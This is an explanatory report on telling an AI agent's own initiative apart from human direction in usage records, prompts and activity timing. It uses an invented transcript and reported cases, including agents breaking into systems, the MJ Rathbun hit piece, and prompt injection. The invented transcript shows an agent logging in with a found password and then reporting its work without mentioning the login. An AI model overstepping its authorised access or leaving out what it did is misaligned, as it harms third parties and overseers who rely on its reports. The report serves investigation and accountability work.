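# Telling autonomous AI action apart from human direction in usage records

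## What is a usage record, and when is an action in it the model's own?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many steps without a new message from a human. When an agent does harm, such as breaking into a company's servers, investigators may trace the act to a particular model and still not know whether anyone ordered it. A government or a criminal may have directed the model. A customer may have given it an ordinary job and set it up carelessly. Or the model may have broken in without anyone ordering it to, while doing work that no one meant to be harmful. Most of the evidence for deciding between these explanations is in usage records, which are any stored information about a model's use, such as messages, instructions, actions, times, account data, and approvals.

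The right response to an incident depends on whether an AI acted on its own or a person directed it. *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials advising the President on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players had two hours and a scenario that the researchers had written. But the same uncertainty has since arisen in a real incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, told law enforcement about an intrusion by an autonomous agent without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not announce that its own models had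 done it until five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Investigators can make two opposite mistakes. One is to find a human director where there was none. A state that retaliates on such a finding may hit a country that did nothing. The Al Habtoor Research Centre illustrates this danger with an imagined theft of defence data in which some officials warn against striking the wrong adversary. On a smaller scale, an innocent customer may lose an account or face prosecution. The fault that produced the act also stays in the model, because nobody has a reason to look for it there, and it may affect the next customer too.

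The opposite mistake is to blame the model for something that a person directed. That person escapes blame and can try again, while engineers look for a spontaneous fault in a model that followed instructions. The mistake also gives attackers a defence. Werner, in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, calls "The AI acted on its own" an excuse, and argues that even where the statement is true, it does not settle who is responsible. The classification may also decide whether the police investigate at all. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would limit its scrutiny to models that people had created with the intent of committing a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Under such a policy, an investigator who wrongly concluded that nobody intended the act would close the case.

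### The record of one run

A language model on its own only continues text, one fragment at a time, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains. To make it an agent, someone connects it to a program that sends it a goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to act through software, such as by running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model for its next reply. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or something stops it.

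The growing text is also the core of the evidence. The ordered record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is called a transcript. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the transcripts of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps, by copying a computer's disk before and after each of a series of OpenClaw's actions. OpenClaw writes its transcript as a plain file with one entry per line. Each entry has an identifier and a pointer to an earlier entry, and each message is labeled with its role in the conversation. Each tool call is recorded with the tool's name, the exact arguments and its own number. The result repeats that number, so an investigator can match each request with its result.

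The following record is invented and much shortened. A kitchenware shop has set up an agent to compare prices, and an employee gives it a task.

| Line | Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Standing instructions, written by the shop | Collect competitors' prices from public web pages. Place no orders. Do not hand in incomplete tables. |
| 2 | 09:00:04 | User message, account K-114 | Request for the current prices of forty pans at suppliers A, B and C |
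| 3 | 09:00:10 | Tool calls and results | Agent opens the catalogues of A and B and copies eighty prices |
| 4 | 09:04:51 | Tool call and result | Agent opens C's catalogue, which displays prices only to registered dealers |
| 5 | 09:04:58 | Chain of thought | C's prices are missing; a price list may lie elsewhere on C's site |
| 6 | 09:05:03 | Approval point | Agent requests permission to run a script that searches C's site for files; the employee allows it at 09:05:40 |
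| 7 | 09:06:22 | Tool result | The script returns an unprotected backup file containing a dealer's user name and password |
| 8 | 09:06:29 | Tool call | Agent enters that user name and password in C's login form |
| 9 | 09:06:31 | Tool result | Login succeeds; dealer prices appear |
| 10 | 09:08:15 | Message to the user | Table of 120 prices, with no mention of the login |

A similar case occurred on June 18, 2026, when an OpenAI agent whose task was to research public spending on healthcare ran into blocks and then broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, Live Science reported.

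### Which fields exist, and who holds them

Line 1 of the invented record contains standing instructions, which are text that the agent receives in every session, such as a system prompt or a file describing its personality or memories. The operator is whoever sets up the agent and writes these instructions, here the shop. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually serves it over the internet. Press accounts often fail to distinguish the operator from the developer. Martin's *Control. Ownership. Perspective* pointed out that when tests by the UK's AI Security Institute went wrong in the summer of 2026, the institute was running the operation, although the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

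Line 5 is a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Not every record contains it, and some developers return only a summary. Line 6 is an approval point, where the agent waits for a person to allow the next step. OpenClaw has a component that can hold a risky tool call until someone explicitly approves it.

The role label can mislead a reader who is looking for a human, because it marks only a position in the conversation. An agent can start a second agent and give it a task, and the second agent's transcript then shows that task as a message from the user, though no person wrote it. Gruber and Hilgert advise investigators to trace such entries back to the run that produced them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives another example of a record that omits where a task came from. One agent delegates a task to another, which uses an outside service and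 receives sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's request to the service but no trace of the agent that started the job, so a reader can identify only the immediate executor.

One remedy is to store the whole chain with every tool call. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, proposes that each entry list the person or body at the start of the chain, every agent in between, the agent that chose the action, the agent that issued it, the tool, and the authority that applied at the time. It also warns against summaries such as "the agent decided X", which reduce several agents' work to one line and make it impossible to tell a delegated decision from an autonomous one.

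Even a well-kept record is rarely all in one place. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that calls a model over the internet. It assumes that the company serving the model keeps the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call, but cannot see the machine on which the agent runs or what the tools do there. The operator controls that machine, the instructions and the tools. The victim sees the harmful actions, the network traffic and the accounts that the agent used, but none of these identifies the session behind them. Cloud and identity providers also hold part of the record, because their systems log sign-ins and the use of access tokens. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga notes that an affected company's logs of this kind belong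 to the company, and he values them because the agent does not write them.

| Holder | What it normally has | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, or another company serving the model | Text in and out of each model call, time, session, account | Events on the operator's machine; effects on outside systems |
| Operator | Standing instructions, tool settings, transcript, approvals, scheduled jobs | Full reasoning, where the developer returns only a summary |
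| Cloud or identity provider | Sign-ins, access tokens, use of its own services | The instructions and messages behind them |
| Victim | Actions on its own systems, source addresses, accounts used | The model, the session and the person behind the account |

For the price-collecting agent, supplier C's records would show a dealer's login at 09:06:29 from an unfamiliar address, but not that a program had typed the password. The developer's records would contain the words of line 8, but the developer would have to rely on the text the shop's software sent back to tell whether the login succeeded. Someone has to link the two sets of records, and Chocron and colleagues propose doing so with a planted marker. An authorised body places a distinctive string where the agent will read it, then asks the developer to search its logs for that string within a narrow span of time. Chocron and colleagues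 report near-perfect detection when the operator does not try to evade it, and they develop subtler markers for operators who do. The search identifies an account, which is much more than most victims have today, but it does not show whether the account's owner wanted the act. The method also does not work for an agent whose model runs entirely on the operator's own hardware.

Usage records may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that as of August 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. They also found that both Anthropic and OpenAI then offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete inputs and outputs for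 every component of an agent, partly because nobody can otherwise perform a re-run test, in which the same model is run again from the recorded situation to see how often the act recurs. Common rules for such logs are still in preparation. The US standards agency NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, including what counts as forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

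### Four questions about one act

"Did the AI do it?" combines four questions that can have different answers: who carried out the steps (execution), who first introduced the aim or the harmful means to it (origination), whether the act fell within what a person had permitted (authorisation), and whether a person knew what was happening and let it continue (knowledge).

International lawyers face a similar problem with state cyberattacks. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes the state whose system acted, the party that deployed the system, and the person who commanded the deployment, and insists that a finding about one does not establish a finding about another. In a case involving China, it says public evidence cannot settle the question of command, because the official US advisory identifies the actor but no commander who authorised the operation. A customer's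 agent raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and each question needs its own evidence.

In the invented record, execution is the easiest to establish. The model composed the tool call in line 8, and the shop's software carried it out. No human typed the password. Supplier C's server log, which the agent could not have written, would confirm the time and the account used.

Origination differs between the run's aim and its means. The employee introduced the aim of collecting prices in line 2, but the model introduced the harmful means, which was logging in with someone else's password. Neither the standing instructions nor the request mentions logging in, and the approval in line 6 concerns a search for files. The password came from a backup file on supplier C's site, but that file held only credentials and no suggestion that anyone use them. Logging in with them first appears in the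 model's own output.

The shop had not authorised the login, because line 1 confines the agent to public pages and a dealer-only area is not public. Permission to use a tool does not cover every use of it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. Supplier C had not authorised the login either, since it had given access to one dealer and nobody else. If the agent had paused before line 8 and the employee had approved the login, the shop would have authorised it but supplier C still would not have, because the employee could not consent on C's behalf.

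Knowledge is the hardest of the four to determine from this record. Nothing in it indicates that the employee, who approved a search and received a table, knew of the login. But it doesn't show that the employee was unaware of the login either, because it contains no account of what was on the employee's screen. OpenClaw, for example, withholds reasoning and tool details from the user with some models but does not enforce that filter with others, so Gruber and Hilgert tell investigators to distinguish what the disk contains from what the user could observe. The answer may also change after the run. If the shop's manager reads the transcript that afternoon and starts the same job the next morning without mentioning passwords, the shop knows about the login and has let the practice continue.

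### What counts as the model's own initiative

Given these answers, a model acts on its own initiative when it introduced the harmful aim or means and no person had asked for it, explicitly or by clear implication. Line 8 meets this definition. The demand for complete tables in line 1 puts some pressure on the agent, but few people would read it as a request to use a stranger's password. If an employee had approved the login knowing fully what it involved, that would have counted as asking for it, even though the idea came from the model. The manager who repeats the job after reading the transcript comes close to asking by implication.

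An unauthorised action is not necessarily the model's own. An employee who tells the agent to use a stolen password may break the shop's rules as plainly as the agent did in line 8, but the employee has chosen the means. The person who originates an action also need not be the user or the operator. Suppose an outsider had planted a sentence in the backup file telling any AI agent to log in and copy the dealer prices. The originator would then be whoever wrote that sentence. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads while working. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real vulnerability of this type, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by its user.

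The nearest official counterpart is a set of voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced agents, published on October 16, 2026 by NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines an "SI control incident" (it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where others write AI) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action, so acts resulting from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor in the model count as instructed. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga objects that this leaves a blind spot for the companies affected. His objection is fair for victims who need help, since the damage is the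 same either way. But the agencies' definition is right for determining where an act came from, because an injected instruction has a human author whom investigators can look for.

The agencies' category still differs from own initiative in some cases. A control incident requires a breach of the operator's limits, but an agent can introduce a harmful means that those limits don't cover. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent told to reduce cancellations, which finds that making customers feel guilty keeps them from leaving and escalates its messages until it is harassing them. No one asked it to harass customers, and there may have been no rule against it.

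The definition refers to the harmful aim or means, not to the run as a whole, because a human always provides the starting point. "For AI agents, autonomy always begins with something a human hands it," Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science, and he attributes much apparent autonomy to agents filling gaps in their instructions. This is an accurate description of how agents work, but it doesn't make every action the human's. Every run of the shop's agent begins with an employee's request. If that made each later step the employee's, the records could never distinguish an employee who asked for prices from one who asked for a break-in. Degioanni also says that people set the goals while agents decide how to reach them, which is all the definition requires. Broad goals are harder to classify because they can leave so much open that a harmful step might be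 a fair reading of the request. Gruber and Hilgert allow for these cases with a scale that runs from directly instructed, through interpretations of an ambiguous instruction, to autonomously initiated. They add "indeterminate" for acts that can't be placed on the scale from the available evidence.

Saying that the model introduced the use of the password means that this step appears first in the model's output and that no earlier text from a person called for it. An investigator can check both by reading the record. "Own initiative" therefore means that the step had no human source, not that the model wanted the prices. Ezell and colleagues take the same approach when they classify an agent's failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. They treat these as observable flaws in behaviour and expressly decline to infer a human-like mental state. People who disagree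 about whether language models are conscious should still classify line 8 in the same way.

People can also direct a highly automated action, although press reports often treat automation as if it were the model's own initiative. In the espionage campaign known as GTG-1002, AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work while human hackers oversaw the attack, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported. An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 was also called "autonomous". In about four days the attacker mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. But Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, said in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that people had selected the targets, defined the objectives and reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised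 test. Surace was commenting from outside the investigation, but if his account is right, people set the harmful aim from the start and the agents carried out nearly all of the attack.

Scheduled work can cause the same confusion. OpenClaw can start a job at a set hour with no message from anyone, so an investigator who reads only that run will see an agent that seems to act unprompted. The file of scheduled jobs may show that its owner ordered the job a week earlier. The reverse also happens. In the shop example, a person set the task, was available during the run and approved one of its steps, but the login was still the model's idea. Counting steps would not reveal this, because the run would have been about as automated if the agent had stopped at line 4 and reported that supplier C does not publish its prices.

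## What do prompts and standing instructions show?

A model's output depends heavily on the text it has just received, so if a person directed a harmful act through an agent, the direction will usually be somewhere in what the agent had read. An investigator collects all the text the agent had read before the act and establishes who wrote each piece, because an order counts as human direction only if a human wrote it. The investigator then grades each piece written by a person according to whether that person ordered the act, clearly implied it, did not address it or forbade it.

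### Collecting what the agent had read

The latest user message is often a small part of the prompt the model receives. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when someone messages an OpenClaw agent, a program called the gateway adds the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools before calling the model. A skill is a package of code with plain-language directions for using it.

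The model also receives the standing instructions, and the operator may not have written all of them. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper on a model that runs on the user's own device, contains a sample OpenClaw system prompt stating that the agent has no independent goals, must not seek power or bypass safeguards, and should pause and ask if instructions conflict. General lines like these can come with the software, and the operator may never have read them. An investigator who took them for the operator's own words could wrongly conclude that the operator had set these prohibitions.

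The investigator needs each text as it stood at the time of the act. According to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md and inserts its contents into the system prompt at every call to the model. If someone changes the file on Wednesday, a copy made on Friday will not match what the model received on Tuesday. The investigator should leave out text that the agent never opened and text that arrived after the act. Later text cannot have directed the act, but it may help show whether a person later knew about it and approved.

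### Who wrote each piece?

The label "user" doesn't prove that a person wrote a message, since another agent or a nightly script may have sent it. According to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent then works without a new message from anyone. The tools in the *Muse Glimmer 30B* sample include one for scheduling jobs, so an agent can write a request that it will receive later.

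A scheduled job that the owner set up counts as the owner's order. If the agent created the job during an earlier run, the next step is to examine that run and whatever led the agent to create the job. The best evidence that a person wrote an instruction usually lies outside its text, such as a sign-in to the messaging account or a file change made while the agent was idle. However, a sign-in identifies only an account, which several people may share.

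A file of standing instructions can have several authors. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md contains the line "This file is yours to evolve", according to the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent can rewrite the file while it runs, so a line in it may come from the people who wrote the template, the operator or the agent. Instructions can also come from strangers through skills. Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection, and an agent can add skills to itself, according to *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents for weaknesses. ClawHub held at least 5,705 skills when *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) described it. An agent may therefore be following instructions that its operator has never seen.

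If the agent wrote a line in its own instruction file, the investigator should treat the line as output and ask what led to it. Suppose an agent adds "never accept a refusal" to its file on Monday, and on Thursday it harasses someone who has refused it. No person wrote that line, although by Thursday it looks like an order from the operator. Permission to edit the file is not a request for any particular edit. Unless earlier human text called for the line, the harassment is the model's own initiative and originates in Monday's edit.

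Prompt injection is a third possible source of direction, besides the people in charge of the agent and the model itself. The model receives the text of a web page as a tool result, together with the owner's request, and that label doesn't stop it from following a command on the page. A rule against this in the standing instructions protects only partly, since the model has to interpret the rule too. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* classes the limits in SOUL.md as a soft constraint that a well-made injection can bypass, and recommends fixed checks where the program carries out tool calls.

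To find an injection, the investigator searches the tool results before the act for commands and compares them with what the agent did. An unusual web address or phrase that appears on the page and then in the agent's next tool call links the command to the act. A command on a page does not prove that the agent obeyed it, because many injections fail. Outside text can also be useful to the agent without being an injection, like the password file in the kitchenware shop's record, which contained no command.

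### Grading what people wrote

The grade applies to the harmful aim or means, not to the task as a whole. Orders and prohibitions are usually easy to recognise, but telling implication from silence takes more judgement. One test is whether the agent could have followed the text in some ordinary way without the harmful act. The shop's agent could obey "Do not hand in incomplete tables" by handing in no table and explaining why, so that line counts as silence about other people's passwords. A request to read a colleague's private mailbox tonight without her noticing doesn't mention passwords either, but it counts as implication because there is no innocent way to carry it out.

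The meaning of a short message depends on what it answers. "Go ahead" is an order to break in if the agent has just described the break-in, but a much narrower instruction if the agent has only proposed to "look further".

A reviewer should not average the grades, because one order from a person is enough to make the act that person's, even if ten lines of standing text forbid it. The prohibitions still matter to authorisation, since they may mean that an employee broke the operator's rules. If no person ordered or implied the act, the originator is the model or an outsider, whether the text forbids the act or doesn't mention it. The act is unauthorised if the text forbids it, but may or may not be authorised if the text doesn't mention it.

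### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a programmer, and people argued for weeks about whether anyone had told it to. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for Python with about 130 million downloads a month. An account called MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, had proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every new contribution. In a second post, copied by the AI Incident Database, he explained that the maintainers had also set the task aside for beginners to learn on.

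The agent researched his record and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Some details in the post were invented. The agent then linked to it under the closed request and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder", as Willison (2026) reported in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It later apologised.

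Nobody knew who ran the agent, so the first evidence was its public activity. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub actions using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The actions continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern does strongly suggest that the agent executed the actions itself, since a person working by hand would have had to sleep, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent originated them. As Shambaugh later acknowledged, the operator could have sent it a message at any time during those hours. He also tried to chart activity by time of day, but much of the activity was replies to other people's comments, so the chart probably reflected when US users were awake.

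In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own jobs for checking mentions, finding projects and submitting code, and to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub. The operator reported otherwise giving it little supervision and sending replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

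The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator claimed to have said only that it should act more professionally. In the statement as Shambaugh reproduces it, one line says that the operator "did tell it what to say", apparently because a "not" is missing. The agent had also given a slightly different account. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, it said that after the incident its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Both accounts could be true if they describe different messages, but confirming that would require the messages themselves.

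### Style and typing errors

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which contains mistakes that language models seldom make unless asked to. One line calls the agent a god of scientific programming, with "Your a" in place of "You're a", and another tells it to support the "1st ammendment". Shambaugh considers these lines distinctly human. That inference is reasonable for the two lines but not for the rest of the file, much of which he thinks resembles AI writing and some of which closely follows OpenClaw's template. A misspelling also doesn't identify who made it, and an agent can copy a misspelled line from elsewhere.

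Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. This is evidence about how the text reached the blog, but AI-written text pasted from the same word processor could also have curly apostrophes.

The attack itself had many habits of AI prose, including dashes, bold type and short leading questions. These indicate that a model chose the words, but a person could still have chosen the target, since people often decide what to say and let a model write it. For example, when some readers of Shambaugh's blog took a comment for the work of a bot, a reply under the commenter's name admitted that AI had generated the text but insisted that the commenter was human.

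Automatic detectors of AI-written text are of little use on prompts as short as this operator's, because they combine many weak clues and a short message contains few. If each word raised the odds of AI authorship by one percent, 1,100 words would raise them about 57,000-fold, but seven words would raise them by only 7 percent. Real words are not independent clues, so a detector would gain less than this from the long text, but the short one would remain almost uninformative. In 2023, OpenAI described its own detector as very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and it withdrew the tool within six months. For a message such as "respond how you want", the account and device that sent it are far better evidence than its wording.

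### What the instructions asked for

If the operator's account and the published file are genuine, the main texts can be graded as follows. The harmful means here is the personal attack, not the decision to write about the rejected code.

| Text | Probable author | Bearing on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix bugs in scientific software | Operator | Silent |
| Blog often and document dealings on GitHub | Operator | Ordered posts of this general kind; silent about attacking anyone |
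| "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me" | Operator | Silent; gave up the chance to review replies |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Push back when necessary" | Operator or agent | Implied a forceful reply; did not clearly imply a personal attack |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Probably a person, given the misspelling beside it | Silent |
| "Don't be an asshole" | Unknown | Forbade it, on an ordinary reading |
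| Act more professionally | Operator | None, because it came afterwards |

Judging by these texts, the operator had asked for a post about the rejected request but not for an attack on Shambaugh's character. An agent can answer a maintainer's refusal forcefully without speculating about his psychology or searching for his personal information. The combative lines help explain the attack, and Shambaugh thinks they primed the agent for drama, but an instruction can make an act more likely even if the operator didn't ask for it. The operator may well be to blame for leaving such an agent unsupervised, but the attack would still be the model's own initiative in the sense used here.

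The file's one rule is followed by "Everything else is fair game", but this permission does not change the result, because it does not introduce the idea of attacking a reviewer. It does matter to authorisation, since an operator who permits nearly everything has little ground to complain of a breach.

### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving the attack, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or knowingly approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The estimates are his alone, and he was the target, but he published his evidence for each.

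Much of his evidence for autonomous operation concerns how the agent worked. The blog and the account's pattern of activity already existed, and every action went through GitHub's command-line tool, which agents are known to handle well. The request, the attack and the apology all fell within the 59 hours. The agent produced long posts one after another, faster than a person could have written them by hand, and they contained both research and obvious factual errors. This evidence counts heavily against a human impostor, but it hardly helps distinguish between the other two explanations, because an operator who typed one sentence ordering the attack would have left the same public traces.

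Shambaugh also relies on statements from the operator and the agent. The operator denied directing the attack, and the agent commented that guidance came only afterwards. The SOUL.md in the operator's statement matched the one in a post by the agent, apart from several missing lines at the end. But the operator controlled the agent's accounts and could have written or ordered any of these texts, so they are not independent evidence. Shambaugh had earlier called the agent's comment confused, because it also claimed that the agent had deployed itself, and had advised against giving it much weight.

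The conduct of the agent and its operator is weak evidence of whether a human directed the attack. Some facts suggest the agent was unsupervised. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and the attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was minding the blog. There was also little reason beforehand to expect the story to spread, and the operator eventually came forward. As evidence for human direction, Shambaugh lists the operator's anonymity, half-hearted apology and six-day delay, and the possibility that the whole statement was made up. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading. That could have been a motive for directing the attack, but he thinks opportunistic outsiders more likely created it. One of his readers argued that a human was role-playing as the agent, because the attack's tone differs too much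 from that of the agent's other posts.

In support of the impostor theory, Shambaugh notes that no attack of this type had happened before. He also cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. As he points out, it is unclear how much of that activity came from people prompting real agents. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often no agent is involved.

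Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate covers two versions of events. In one, the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md and carelessly released the agent. In the other, the agent edited the file until it became combative, perhaps influenced by what it had read on Moltbook, where it spent some time early on. The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between the two and gives no separate odds for them. The distinction matters for origination because a line would be human direction if the operator wrote it with retaliation in mind, but not if the agent wrote it. The published text contains no explicit order to retaliate.

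He does not give separate odds for an outsider's instruction. The agent read GitHub comments and Moltbook posts, where anyone could have left it a command. A commenter reported many injection attempts around the agent's code after the story spread. Nothing public suggests that an injection caused the original attack, but no outsider has seen everything the agent read before it.

### The records that were missing

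*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* describes how OpenClaw stores its data on the machine where it runs, with no central server between user and agent. The operator therefore held the records that would settle whether the agent acted on its own, and Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

The edit history of SOUL.md could have shown whether the operator or the agent made the file combative. OpenClaw's transcripts record tool calls, so a change by the agent should appear as a call that altered the file. A line that no such call added would have come from a person or from other software. The file also included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change, so the operator's chat may have contained dated notices. Shambaugh asked for this history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only the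 text of the file.

The operator's messages from the hours after the request was closed and before the attack was published could help show whether the operator directed the attack. An order to expose Shambaugh would have established human direction. If the agent had reported the rejection and the operator had answered "you respond, dont ask me", the operator would have known about the dispute and left the reply to the agent. If the agent had first described the attack it was planning, the same answer would have been approval.

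The companies that served the models might also have held some of this. The operator switched between several so that none would see everything the agent did. But OpenClaw sends SOUL.md and chat history with every call, so the single call that produced the attack contained the file as it stood then and probably some recent messages. One company's copy could therefore have been enough, though investigators would have needed to identify the right account before the company deleted the text. A model running on the operator's own hardware would have left no such copy.

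Shambaugh also asked anyone claiming the agent as theirs to prove it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. This is a sound check against impostors, but it shows only that the person controls the account when they post the key, not that a file or message published later is authentic.

### When no order appears in the prompts

Several observers of the Rathbun case objected to calling it autonomous because nobody had seen the prompts. "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt," one reader commented under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026). 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that public information could not distinguish an autonomous agent from a human pretending to be one. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that a person could easily prompt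 a bot to behave this way while keeping full control. Later accounts do not necessarily add evidence. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls the incident an autonomous attack, but its source for the incident is Shambaugh's own report.

The absence of an order is stronger evidence against human direction when the record would probably have contained any order given. Shambaugh puts the odds of human direction versus autonomous operation at 20 to 75. A private message from the operator would never appear on GitHub, so its absence there leaves those odds unchanged. Suppose instead that the operator released a message log with a 90 percent chance of containing any order given. If the log contained no order, the odds would fall to 2 to 75, or a little under 3 percent for direction. The 90 percent is invented, and that probability would be lower if the operator could edit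 the log before releasing it.

To draw this inference, an investigator therefore needs the complete text that the model received before the act, from every channel, including the version of each standing file that applied at the time. The investigator must also identify who wrote each line that might have requested the act, and search web pages, skills and other outside material for injected commands. Human-written texts must be read together as well as individually, because two messages that are each innocent may together amount to a clear request. The inference also requires that the record is genuine and that no order could have come through an unrecorded channel.

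A person can also direct a model without writing a prompt, by training it to respond in a certain way to a trigger. The transcript would then contain the trigger, which might be an innocent-looking word, but no instruction. This is unlikely when a customer uses a developer's standard model, but it is a real possibility when the operator has trained or modified the model.

The invented shop record would meet these conditions if it were complete and the shop used a standard model. The Rathbun evidence falls short of nearly all of them, starting with the operator's messages. The best explanation of the attack is still that the agent acted on its own initiative, but the public record does not establish this.

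## What does the timing of activity show?

An outsider who cannot obtain an agent's prompts can often obtain the times of its actions, because the sites it visits record them. Three patterns suggest that software is acting: actions that come faster than a person could perform them, activity that continues without a break for sleep, and intervals more regular than a person would keep. These patterns are evidence about execution but not origination, because software can keep the same pace whether a person or the model supplied the idea. They also take many events to detect, so in the kitchenware example, supplier C could learn little from the timing of the agent's single login.

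### Speed

People type about 220 to 260 characters a minute, according to *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), which used that range to look for participants whose replies were too long for the time they took. At that rate, a 763-character comment takes about three minutes to type. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) found that an agent called eudaemon_0 published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Over eleven days, the agent produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments, and nearly half of the comments came within five seconds of the one before.

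Such patterns rule out a person typing each comment into the site as it appeared. Lewis goes further and argues that they rule out a human puppeteer, but the interval between two comments depends on when software sent them, not on how long anyone took to write them. A person could write two long comments in advance and submit both with a script, a fixed program that repeats set steps. The number of eudaemon_0's comments is better evidence that a model wrote them, since few people would write more than 500 a day in advance.

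Even if the model wrote every word, the owner may have chosen the subject. Eudaemon_0 posted mostly about trust between agents, and its regular job was building a security tool in the same field for its owner. The owner may have asked it to promote the subject, or the model may have carried it over from its work, and the intervals between posts would look the same either way. Similarly, humans oversaw the GTG-1002 espionage campaign even though its requests came faster than people could have made them.

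Some activity is too fast even for an agent that reads before it writes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 40 days of Moltbook data and reports one account with 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The researchers think intervals this short fit scripts better than agents that read, think and then post. An investigator therefore has to distinguish agents from ordinary scripts as well as from people.

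*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested whether an agent using a web browser pauses while the model processes the page and plans, then acts in a quick burst. This would produce gaps of under a second within bursts and longer gaps between them. The rate of mouse-movement events and the almost constant length of clicks were more useful for detecting agents. Those signs come from the software that operates the browser, so they are weak evidence that a language model is choosing the actions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that agents use many of the same interfaces as people and ordinary bots, and that a script can pose as an agent.

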